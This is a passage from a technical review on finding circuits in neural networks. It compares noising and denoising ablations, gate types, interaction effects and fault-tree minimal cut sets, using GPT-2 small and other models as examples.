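Noising one head moves us from the top row to one of the middle rows. The AND output falls from 1 to 0 whichever head we noise, so noising finds both AND heads, but the OR output stays at 1, so it finds neither OR head. Denoising one head moves us from the bottom row to a middle row. The AND output stays at 0 and the OR output rises to 1, so denoising finds both OR heads but neither AND head. Either method finds both ADDER heads.

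These gates describe success, so a fault tree would swap AND and OR.

Heimersheim and Nanda also give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's clean activation has no effect because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron's works because it already reflects both words.

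In the toy system of U, P and B, noising one component at a time finds only U. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the information that U extracts, denoising finds all three components. Restoring U lets P and B recompute the answer, and restoring P or B brings back an answer computed from a clean U. Neither result alone separates U from the alternatives P and B, but the two together do, because only U appears in both.

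### AND, OR and ADDER gates in circuits

Chen and colleagues apply this comparison to the connections in a circuit. A gate consists of a receiving component and the connections that feed it. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then sort the connections by where they appear:

- connections found only by noising belong to AND gates;
- connections found only by denoising belong to OR gates;
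- connections found by both belong to ADDER gates.

The ADDER group also includes components with only one input that matters. Both searches find that input's connection, so the rule classifies the component as ADDER even though it has no second important input to add.

The sorting also works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER connections that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule wrongly labels them AND. Chen and colleagues measured this mismatch and found it smallest when the noising circuit had between 1.03 and 1.12 times as many connections as the denoising circuit, so they used the same number for both.

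From the gates they derive which connections a circuit needs. They call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's output by itself, and complete if the model loses the behaviour when one removes the circuit. (Wang and colleagues used "complete" differently, for a circuit that responds to damage as the model does.) Their corollary has two parts:

- The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND connection, every ADDER connection and one connection from each OR gate.
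- The smallest complete circuit contains every OR connection, every ADDER connection and one connection from each AND gate.

In fault-tree terms, which Chen and colleagues don't use, a faithful circuit in this sense is a path set and a complete one is a cut set. As with the hitting sets for the toy system, a path set needs only one of the alternatives to preserve the behaviour, while a cut set must include all of them to destroy it.

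The corollary assumes that each gate's receiver connects directly to the output, as Chen and colleagues state in an earlier version of their paper. When gates are stacked, it requires more connections than necessary. In one of their examples, two connections feed $B_1$ through an AND gate, two feed $B_2$ through an OR gate, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ feed $C$ through an ADDER gate. Their smallest complete circuit has five of the six connections. But removing only the two connections into $C$ cuts off everything behind them, so the other three in the circuit are unnecessary.

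### What the combined search finds

Most programs that search for circuits use noising, but they treat OR gates differently. ACDC tests connections one after another and permanently removes those with little effect. It therefore removes every connection in an OR gate except the last one it tests, which by then has no alternative. EAP uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others are intact, so it misses every connection in the gate. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep, with the aim of reproducing the output with a small circuit. One connection from each OR gate is enough for that, so it removes the rest.

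Chen and colleagues changed all three programs to use both directions. For example, the new ACDC adds a connection's effect in the normal run to its effect in the corrupted run and compares the total with a cut-off. This at most doubles the computation. Chen and colleagues then removed the circuits these programs found from GPT-2 small and measured its accuracy on the sentences about Mary and John. Lower accuracy means that removing the circuit left fewer alternatives in the model.

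| Program | Connections removed | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| EAP | 100 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| EAP | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

EAP gains the most, as expected, because it misses OR gates entirely. ACDC gains little, and at 100 connections its gain is about the size of the reported spread between runs. Denoising alone accounts for most of the improvement in every row except the first. In the other test, where the circuit has to work alone, the denoising circuits did worse than the noising circuits, while the combined circuits did about as well as the noising circuits.

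The team also searched for the circuit behind a model's harmful answers and removed it. Accuracy at reproducing those answers fell from 92.74% to 29.17% when they removed EAP's circuit, and to 13.21% when they removed the combined one. They report no measure of what else the model lost, so general damage could explain part of the larger drop with the combined circuit.

The gates that ACDC recovered for the name task fit the heads' known roles. OR gates mostly join connections from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly join connections from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needs input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. The number of gates of each type is less informative because it partly depends on the program used. ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of each connection type,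 while Edge Pruning finds mostly ADDER connections.

OR gates may also explain why repeated searches return different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. With circuits of 1,000 connections, noising circuits differed from one another more than combined circuits did. The gap was 89.6 connections for Edge Pruning, 21.8 for ACDC and 4.7 for EAP. EAP varies least, presumably because it never has to choose between the members of an OR gate.

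Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, saw the same thing in five Pythia models. The models had to continue a sequence by copying what had followed it earlier in the prompt. The researchers ran ACDC 15 times per model, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and got 75 circuits. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens but worked about equally well on both. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers didn't sort connections into gates, but they suggest that redundant pathways let ACDC keep different connections in each run. Finding two circuits with different connections is therefore only weak evidence that a model has two mechanisms.

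### Measuring the interaction between two parts

Sorting parts into gates hides how strongly they depend on each other. To measure this, let $D(S)$ be the damage from ablating the set $S$, meaning the fall in the behaviour. The interaction effect of two parts is their joint damage minus their separate damages:

$$I(A,B) = D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{A\}) - D(\{B\}).$$

It is also the amount by which A's effect grows once B is gone, since $D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{B\})$ is the damage from ablating A in a model that already lacks B. With the joint damage scaled to 1, the three ideal cases are:

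| Parts | $D(\{A\})$ | $D(\{B\})$ | $D(\{A,B\})$ | $I(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Needed together | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Any other split of the damage between additive parts also gives 0. The place of additive parts in a fault tree depends on the threshold for failure. In the last row, each part is a cut set by itself if failure means losing at least 40% of the behaviour, but only the pair is a cut set if the threshold is 60%.

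Papers disagree about what to call a negative value. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablates pairs of heads in a model that classifies jets of particles, and calls a pair redundant if the joint damage is smaller than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same wording for attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models. In these cases, removing the second part adds little to the damage from removing the first, which is typical of parts that are needed together. Interchangeable parts, which engineers call redundant, give a positive value.

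Real pairs fall between the ideal cases, and sometimes outside them. The table below is calculated from published figures. The first three rows use Chen and colleagues' measurements for pairs of connections in GPT-2 small, in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved. The other rows use differences in logits, taken from Gong and colleagues for the name movers and backups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues for the next three rows, and the jet study for the last. The row for the name movers and backups treats each group as a single part. Ablating both groups together does 2.2 times the total damage of ablating each group separately, but 1.9 times the total damage of ablating the eleven heads one at a time.

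| Pair | Separate damages | Joint damage | Interaction | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND connections | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.44 | −0.88 |
| OR connections | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.28 | +0.26 | +0.93 |
| ADDER connections | 0.33, 0.29 | 0.65 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Name movers, backups (as whole groups) | 0.28, 0.30 | 1.30 | +0.72 | +0.55 |
| MLP layers 1 and 2, greater-than task | 0.37, 0.52 | 1.11 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
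| S-inhibition 8.6, induction 5.5 | 1.21, 1.08 | 1.79 | −0.50 | −0.28 |
| S-inhibition 8.6, negative name mover 10.7 | 1.21, −1.25 | 0.60 | +0.63 | +1.06 |
| Two jet-classifier heads | 2.24 in total | 0.73 | −1.51 | −2.07 |

The first three rows look like clean gates partly because of how Chen and colleagues chose them. A noising search discards a connection when removing it has little effect, so removing a connection labelled OR on its own is almost guaranteed to do little damage. The other rows are less clean. The name movers and backups are about halfway between additive and interchangeable, because each group also does work that the other doesn't replace. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backups as lossy for this reason. If a backup does nothing until the primary part fails, and then makes up for 70% of the loss, the scaled interaction is +0.7.

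Heads 5.5 and 8.6 work in sequence, since S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 read what induction heads such as 5.5 write. The result for this pair is only −0.28, not near the −1 one might expect, so each head must also do a good deal that doesn't depend on the other.

In a coherent system, ablating one part never does more damage than ablating both, and no ablation helps. The scaled interaction must then lie between −1 and +1, so a value outside that range is a sign that the system is not coherent. For example, the separate damages from ablating the two jet-classifier heads add up to more than twice the joint damage. Removing one of them therefore hurts more than removing both, so "redundant" is a poor description of the pair.

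The pair of 8.6 and 10.7 is outside the range at the other end. Head 10.7 lowers the score of the right name, and it does about half as much harm when 8.6 is missing. The positive interaction comes from that reduction in harm, not from either head substituting for the other. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover show this pattern. A positive interaction is evidence of interchangeable parts only if neither part's separate damage is clearly negative, so the separate damages need to be reported too. A suppressor with a weak effect would produce a value within the normal range.

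### Larger groups

For more than two parts, one subtracts the interactions of all the smaller groups as well. The general formula, which Gong and colleagues take from combinatorics, is

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, D(R), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad D(S) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

For a single part, $I$ is the damage from removing that part alone. If three parts are interchangeable, removing them does no damage until all three are gone, so the single and pairwise terms are 0 and the three-way term is +1. If three parts are needed together, the single terms are +1, the pairwise terms are −1 and the three-way term is +1. The three-way term is the same in both cases, so its sign is hard to interpret without the single and pairwise terms.

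The toy system combines both patterns. With damage of 1 for a lost behaviour and 0 otherwise,

$$D = u_U + u_P u_B - u_U u_P u_B.$$

The terms with a coefficient of +1 are its minimal cut sets, {U} and {P, B}, and the last term prevents double counting when both sets fail. In every coherent system with pass-or-fail behaviour, the minimal cut sets are exactly the sets that have a non-zero interaction but no smaller subset with one. If $T$ contains no cut set, every $D(R)$ in the formula is 0, so $I(T) = 0$. If $T$ is a minimal cut set, only $D(T)$ is non-zero, so $I(T) = 1$.

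A test of every pair would therefore miss three interchangeable heads completely. A full set of interactions for the eleven name movers and backups has 2,047 terms, and with a graded measure such as the logit difference all of them can differ from 0. (Conditional co-ablation avoids listing them by measuring the sum of all the terms that link a candidate to an ablated group.)

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on scores for pairs. In its example, the right answer is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1. Someone who doesn't know all three bits can only guess, so the bits are needed together. Some standard pair scores are 0 here, because adding a second bit to the first doesn't help. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each pair 1/4 or −1/4, which looks like a weak interaction between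 two parts. Aghilar and colleagues instead propose measuring each pair with every combination of the other parts present or absent, and recording the strongest positive and negative results separately. That is feasible for the ten units in their GPT-2 experiment, but the number of combinations doubles with each unit added.

### Noising measures two effects at once

The same arithmetic applies to one component and the whole of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider four runs. Write $Y_{rc}$ for the logit difference, where $r$ is 1 if the rest of the model receives the clean prompt and 0 if it receives the corrupted one, and $c$ does the same for the component. Then

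$$\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{10}}_{\text{noising}} \;=\; \underbrace{Y_{01}-Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}\right)}_{\text{INT}}.$$

They call the denoising term the pure indirect effect, because the rest of the model stays on the corrupted prompt and the component is the only thing that changes. The noising effect, which they call the natural indirect effect, also includes the interaction INT. (Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect", used it for the denoising quantity.)

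INT has the opposite sign to $I$. If the component and the rest of the model can each produce the behaviour alone, INT is $1-1-1+0=-1$. If the behaviour needs both, INT is $1-0-0+0=+1$. For interactions between several ablated components, however, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same sign convention as $I$. For example, the interaction between the 26 circuit heads and the other 118 is −2.52, which is why ablating all 144 did less damage than ablating the 26.

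They prove that INT depends on how much the component's output changes between the prompts, how much the rest of the model's signal changes, and how far the later computation departs from simple addition. If any of these is zero, INT is zero, so similar prompts should give similar noising and denoising results. They tested this by ranking all the heads in GPT-2 small by each method and calculating the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

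| Task | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word from singular to plural or the reverse | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | the starting year | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger models the two rankings can be almost unrelated, with correlations as low as 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. But a high correlation doesn't mean the experiment is good. The two methods largely agree when the names are swapped, yet noising then fails to detect the induction heads.

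### How each ranking fails

The disagreement for the name task follows the roles of the heads. These are some of the results with three unrelated names, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets:

| Head | Role | Denoising | INT | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
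| 9.0 | backup | 0.08 (12) | −0.10 | −0.02 (128) |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | +0.54 | 0.54 (5) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 (19) | +1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.24 | 1.21 (1) |

When INT is negative, noising makes the heads that write the answer look less important than they are. Head 9.9 has the largest effect of any head when the rest of the model is corrupted, but in a normal run other heads can make up for nearly all of its loss. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also drop in rank. They place between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

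Using the denoising ranking instead removes INT but leaves out other heads. Noising places all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads among the top 26, while denoising places only head 5.5 there. These heads help the model detect that "John" appears twice. In the corrupted sentence no name is repeated, so that information has nothing to apply to, and the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. Neither ranking corrects the other, and a head that ranks high in either one deserves attention.

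A negative INT also doesn't show which heads compensate when others are removed. Head 10.10 has an INT of −0.37 but is one of the backup heads that barely respond to the loss of the name movers, while 10.2, which does respond, has an INT of only −0.07. Finding out which parts can replace each other requires ablating those parts together. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the denoising effect varied across prompts by more than its average size.

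Testing particular pairs of parts can reveal dependencies that a circuit diagram leaves out. Earlier work on the greater-than task described the first MLP layers as a chain in which almost every layer relies on the ones before it. That should make the interactions negative, and most are. But MLP layer 2 has a positive interaction with layer 1 (+0.22) and with layer 3 (+0.13), so it appears to duplicate part of what each of them does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues get similar results whether they replace the outputs with averages or with values from another prompt.

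### Why compiled models show almost no interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding programs on transformers whose circuits they already know. Tracr produces such models by translating a short program into weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 of these models from the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, it was practically zero (below 0.00001) for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where changing a component changed the output.

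This happens because Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it uses. Changing one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two prompts, for example when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects add up, and noising and denoising give the same result.

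Trained models lack this separation, and self-repair makes the effect of one component depend on the state of others. A program that tests components one at a time can recover a compiled circuit perfectly and still miss the backup components in GPT-2 small.

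## Searching for minimal cut sets

A researcher can detect interchangeable parts only by ablating them together, but rarely knows in advance which parts to combine. Engineers can derive every minimal cut set of a system from its finished fault tree. Because a trained network has no such tree, the researcher has to find its cut sets by testing different combinations of parts.

### When the fault tree is known

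The best-known method for deriving minimal cut sets is MOCUS, which Fussell and Vesely proposed in 1972. Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, describes it as the core of many fault tree programs. The algorithm starts from the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain. PTC's *MOCUS*, a help page for commercial reliability software, gives one rule for each type of gate. An OR gate splits the current list into several, one per input, because any single input is enough. An AND gate adds all its inputs to the list, because they must all occur.

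In the toy system, the top event is an OR gate with two inputs, U and a gate G. G is an AND gate with inputs P and B. MOCUS proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one list, [top event].
2. The top event is an OR gate, so split the list into [U] and [G].
3. G is an AND gate, so replace it with both of its inputs. The lists are now [U] and [P, B].

No gates remain, so the cut sets are {U} and {P, B}.

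The method gives the same result if the engineer draws the two routes to the answer as separate branches, so that U appears twice in the tree. The route through P fails if U or P fails, the route through B fails if U or B fails, and the behaviour is lost only if both routes fail. MOCUS produces four lists: [U, U], [U, B], [P, U] and [P, B]. Removing the repeated U turns the first list into {U}. The second and third lists contain U and something else, so they aren't minimal and MOCUS deletes them. That leaves {U} and {P, B} again. In a worked example in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011), the same simplification reduces nine combinations to seven.

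Many newer programs instead use a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions. For the toy system, the first question can be whether U is ablated. If it is, the behaviour is lost. If not, the next question is whether P is ablated, and if it is, the last question is whether B is ablated too. Each path that ends in a loss gives a cut set, which contains the components that got a "yes" on that path. Here the cut sets are {U} and {P, B}.

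The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. If we ask about P first, we have to ask about U on both branches, so the diagram needs four questions instead of three. One of its paths also gives {U, P}, which isn't minimal. Ruijters and Stoelinga report that decision diagrams are usually faster than methods like MOCUS, but can grow exponentially with the number of components if the tree or the order is unfavourable. Even checking whether a given order is the best one is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

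Even when the fault tree is known, finding its minimal cut sets can be hard because their number can grow exponentially with the number of components. In *Quantum Annealing Approaches for Minimal Cut Set Identification in Fault Trees*, Saidi, Deleplanque and colleagues (2026) used a type of quantum computer to search for these sets. It found a variety of valid solutions, but hardware limits kept it from finding all of them in larger trees.

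Engineers often look only for small cut sets, because many components are unlikely to fail at once. That reason doesn't apply to ablation, where the researcher chooses which components to disable. It still makes sense to start with small sets in a language model, because there are fewer of them to test and a small cut set gives more information about each of its members.

### When only ablation can answer

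Without a tree, a researcher can choose a set of components, ablate it and check whether the behaviour disappears. Each test fills in one row of a table like the toy system's, which had eight rows. The table for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ rows, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. The times below assume one second per test, a figure invented for comparison.

| Sets to test | Number | Time |
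|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 2 minutes |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 3 hours |
| Triples | 487,344 | 6 days |
| Sets of four | 17,178,876 | 199 days |
| Sets of five | 481,008,528 | 15 years |
| All subsets of the eleven name movers and backups | 2,048 | 34 minutes |

An exhaustive search is therefore practical only for small sets drawn from the whole model, or for sets of any size drawn from a short list of candidates.

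Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey describes a Monte Carlo search by Vesely and Narum that makes random sets of components fail and records the sets that cause the top event. Further tests then reduce these to minimal cut sets. The search uses only the outcome of each test, so it doesn't require information about the gates. It needs little memory, but it can take many simulations and may miss some cut sets.

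If the system is coherent, we can reduce a known cut set to a minimal one in a single pass. We restore its members one at a time, and ablate a member again only if restoring it brought the behaviour back. Suppose we start with all three components of the toy system ablated and restore U first. The behaviour is still lost, so U stays restored. Restoring P brings the behaviour back, so we ablate P again, and the same happens with B. The result is {P, B}. If we restore P first and then B, the result is {U}.

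This procedure would take eleven tests for the eleven name mover and backup heads of GPT-2 small, which are a cut set at the threshold of 1.5. It would produce one minimal cut set, and testing the heads in a different order might produce another. But repeating the procedure can't prove that every minimal cut set has been found.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues study the same pruning procedure for circuits. Their greedy algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through the components once, removing each one if the circuit stays faithful without it, meaning that it still passes the chosen test of agreement with the full model. They distinguish four grades of minimality that the resulting circuit might have.

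Their example is the six-node network described earlier, which combines its nodes' outputs by exclusive or. The nodes compute $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$, $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $v_6 = 0$, and the correct output is $x_2$.

| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular member breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single member breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
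| Subset-minimal | removing any group of members breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer members | $v_1$ |

The full set of six nodes is only quasi-minimal, because removing $v_1$ breaks the circuit but removing $v_6$ changes nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as their example of quasi-minimality, but those five are also locally minimal.) The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ breaks if any one node is removed, yet removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which gives the right output alone. The pair $v_2, v_4$ works because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and it needs both nodes because neither can produce $x_2 $ by itself, but it is still twice the size of the circuit containing only $v_1$.

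On this network, the greedy algorithm keeps five nodes whatever order it tries them in, although one would be enough. It removes $v_6$ and then stops, because removing any one of the other five nodes makes the output wrong.

In a coherent system, where adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, one pass is enough for subset-minimality. Suppose the algorithm kept a component because the circuit at that moment failed without it. Every later circuit is a subset of that one, so it must also fail if it lacks the component. Any proper subset of the final circuit lacks at least one component that was kept this way, so it can't be faithful. In a system that isn't coherent, even repeated passes guarantee only local minimality.

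The grades also differ in how many tests they require. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. The search puts the components in a fixed order and removes them from the front. The circuit works with nothing removed and fails with everything removed, so at some point in the order, removing one more component breaks a working circuit. Repeatedly halving the interval finds such a point in about eight tests for 144 heads. A single greedy pass takes 144 tests, and repeated passes could take up to 10,440.

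These grades also apply to cut sets, except that we restore members instead of removing them. Unless the system is coherent, restoring members one at a time shows only that a cut set is locally minimal.

### From small cut sets to the smallest circuit

Pruning never guarantees the smallest circuit, even in a coherent system, because the result depends on the order. To find the smallest one, Hadad and colleagues use the hitting-set relation between circuits and cut sets: a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one member of every cut set. Their second algorithm collects small cut sets (their "blocking sets") and uses them to build a circuit:

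1. Ablate every set of size $t$, starting with $t = 1$. Skip any set that contains a cut set already found.
2. Add the sets that destroy the behaviour to the list of cut sets.
3. Find the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every cut set on the list.
4. Test whether that set works as a circuit with everything else ablated. If it does, stop. If not, increase $t$ by one and repeat.

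In the toy system, the single ablations show that {U} is a cut set and that {P} and {B} aren't. The smallest set that hits {U} is {U}, but U can't sustain the behaviour alone. At $t = 2$, the algorithm skips {U, P} and {U, B} because they contain {U}, and tests {P, B}, which is a cut set. The smallest sets that hit both {U} and {P, B} are {U, P} and {U, B}. Either one sustains the behaviour, so the algorithm stops with a circuit of two components. It needs only four different ablations, {U}, {P}, {B} and {P, B}, because keeping {U, P} is the same as ablating B.

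Even if the algorithm runs out of time, it gives a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each cut set, including those not yet found, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does this for the cut sets found so far. In the toy system, the bound is one component after the first round and two after the second. If pruning finds a faithful circuit whose size equals the bound, no smaller one exists and the search can end.

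This lower bound also depends on coherence. On the six-node network, the algorithm would find in its first round that removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ destroys the behaviour. It would add all five to the list, calculate that a circuit needs at least five nodes, confirm that those five work and stop, although the true minimum is one. The bound is wrong because the algorithm treats $\{v_2\}$ as a cut set that every circuit must hit, when $v_1$ alone works.

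Hadad and colleagues ran the algorithm on four small image classifiers, with sets of up to three components. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits and filters in the other three. No circuit found by pruning was smaller than the bound. Some matched it, so no smaller circuit was possible. In some other runs, the hitting set itself passed the faithfulness test. The binary search was the fastest method but left larger circuits than the greedy pass, and the hitting-set method was the slowest.

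The individual tests took most of the time. To guarantee coherence, Hadad and colleagues used their verification software to check that the circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's across whole ranges of inputs and replacement values. For CIFAR-10 photographs, pruning each circuit took about 2,970 seconds when the software checked only small changes to the input, compared with 0.23 seconds when it checked sampled images.

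Depending on the dataset, only 9.5 to 46.5% of the circuits that passed on sampled images stayed within the tolerance for every small change to those images. All the certified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger (19.2 filters instead of 16.5 for CIFAR-10).

Searching every set of up to three heads in GPT-2 small would take 497,784 tests. This would find any redundancy between two or three heads, but it would probably miss the cut sets among the name movers and backups. Those cut sets are likely to have more than three members, because removing all three name movers and one backup still left most of the logit difference.

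### Exhaustive tests on small circuits

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) makes exhaustive testing possible by changing the model. The method ranks the connections by estimated effect, removes the weakest, and trains a low-rank adapter (a small add-on to the model's weights) so that the remaining connections reproduce the original output. It accepts the removal only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 0.05 and the model still predicts ordinary text almost as well. Then it repeats these steps.

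The experiments covered four behaviours, including the one tested with the sentences about Mary and John, in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters. Three runs for each combination of behaviour and model produced 96 circuits, with between 3 and 1,976 connections each. For comparison, GPT-2 small has 2,041 connections between its heads, MLP layers, input and output.

Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 connections, few enough to test every subset, which took 5,952 tests. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller working subset. Of the other eight, seven had one to three more connections than their smallest working subset. In the eighth, the method had kept 12 connections when 3 were enough. The smallest working subsets had between 3 and 9 connections.

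Because every subset was tested, the eleven circuits are certainly minimal path sets of their models, even without assuming coherence. They may not be the smallest, since a circuit made of entirely different connections could have fewer. The same tests also determine which sets of connections are cut sets of each isolated circuit, because removing a set from the circuit is the same experiment as keeping only the rest.

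The circuits in unmodified models were much too large for this. Those that matched the nineteen in accuracy had at least 68 connections and typically 416. A circuit of 68 connections has about $3 \times 10^{20}$ subsets.

Senthil Kumar also removed each whole circuit from its model. For the name task, the median accuracy in choosing between the two names fell from 0.99 to 0.52, which is about chance. Removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. For two of the other behaviours, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00. These circuits are therefore cut sets as well as path sets, like {U, P} in the toy system. They aren't necessarily minimal cut sets, and {U, P} isn't one.

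Senthil Kumar next measured the interaction effect of every pair of connections in 48 runs, using 169,476 ablations. Every circuit contained at least one interacting pair, even those with three connections. Parts that are needed together also interact, so minimal circuits should contain such pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that the circuits contain backups.

One reason for caution in applying these results to ordinary models is that training changed the weights. Across all 96 runs, the condensed circuit typically gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of examples, but giving the same answers doesn't prove that the two models have the same cut sets.

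The method also tends to discard backups. In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for the name task has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It keeps all three name movers but drops three of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar suggests that the ranking gives backups little weight because it measures their effect while the name movers are working. Dropping backups is acceptable when searching for small path sets, since a path set needs only one of several alternatives, but finding the cut sets of the original model requires the discarded alternatives too.

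### A walking circuit in a simulated fly

*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) tested a circuit in a simulated nervous system instead of a language model. The simulation uses a fruit fly's connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. It has 4,604 neurons and produces a walking rhythm when a particular neuron receives a current. An earlier team had reduced it to 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons that link them.

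Mahdavi and colleagues always kept the first 145, because without them there would be no input or output to measure. They ran each set on 32 random parameter draws that their search hadn't used for the simulation, and measured how far the rhythm score fell on average.

| Neurons kept | Total | Average loss | Draws with a working rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and motor neurons only | 145 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
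| The same and any one or two of the three interneurons | 146 or 147 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| The same and all three interneurons | 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| The 148 and a fourth interneuron | 149 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |
| Input and motor neurons and 76 random others, without the three | 221 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |

With 145 neurons fixed, the three interneurons have only eight subsets, so the search within the circuit is complete. All three are necessary in the reduced circuit, so each is a cut set of order one. Removing one from the full simulation might not stop the rhythm, because some of the other 4,456 neurons might take over.

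The fourth interneuron can partly replace one of the original three. With that replacement, the average loss was 0.078, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 that Mahdavi and colleagues mainly used but falls within a tolerance of 0.10. At the looser tolerance, the replaced neuron is no longer strictly necessary. They haven't tested all of the nearly 15 billion possible sets of three interneurons from the full simulation.

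"Certified" in the paper's title means that a set passed statistical tests on new random draws, not that anyone proved it would always work. This is a narrower meaning than in the work of Hadad and colleagues. The average loss for the 148 neurons was well within the tolerance, but the loss on the worst draw was 0.332. The rhythm never failed in 32 draws, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 9%.

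Their search is also relevant to language models because it removes many parts at once. If the simulation still works without a large bundle of neurons, one test has eliminated the whole bundle. If it fails, the search splits the bundle and tests the pieces. In five of seven attempts, the search found a circuit of 148 neurons after 66 to 97 tests. Removing candidates one at a time would have taken thousands of tests.

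Redundancy makes this shortcut less effective. Two bundles may each be safe to remove alone but not together, so the search has to test the combined removal and sometimes go back to removing parts one by one. In small artificial systems, the search never had to go back when both neurons of a pair were needed, but 72.7% of combined removals failed when either neuron was enough.

### What the hardness results rule out

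Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, proved that no algorithm can solve the problem of scale for every circuit unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

Ramaswamy considers an experimenter who can silence any set of an animal's neurons and see whether a behaviour survives. A "degenerate circuit" is a set of neurons that can produce the behaviour with all others silenced, so it is a path set. A "vital set" shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit, so silencing it always abolishes the behaviour. In a coherent system, vital sets are exactly the cut sets. The proof covers six tasks:

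- finding a path set of a given size;
- finding a minimal path set of a given size;
- finding a smallest path set;
- finding every neuron that belongs to all path sets;
- counting the minimal vital sets of a given size;
- finding a minimal vital set of a given size.

For each task, some circuits require a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Sharma and Srivastava (2020) showed in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* that the first four tasks are harder still, among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

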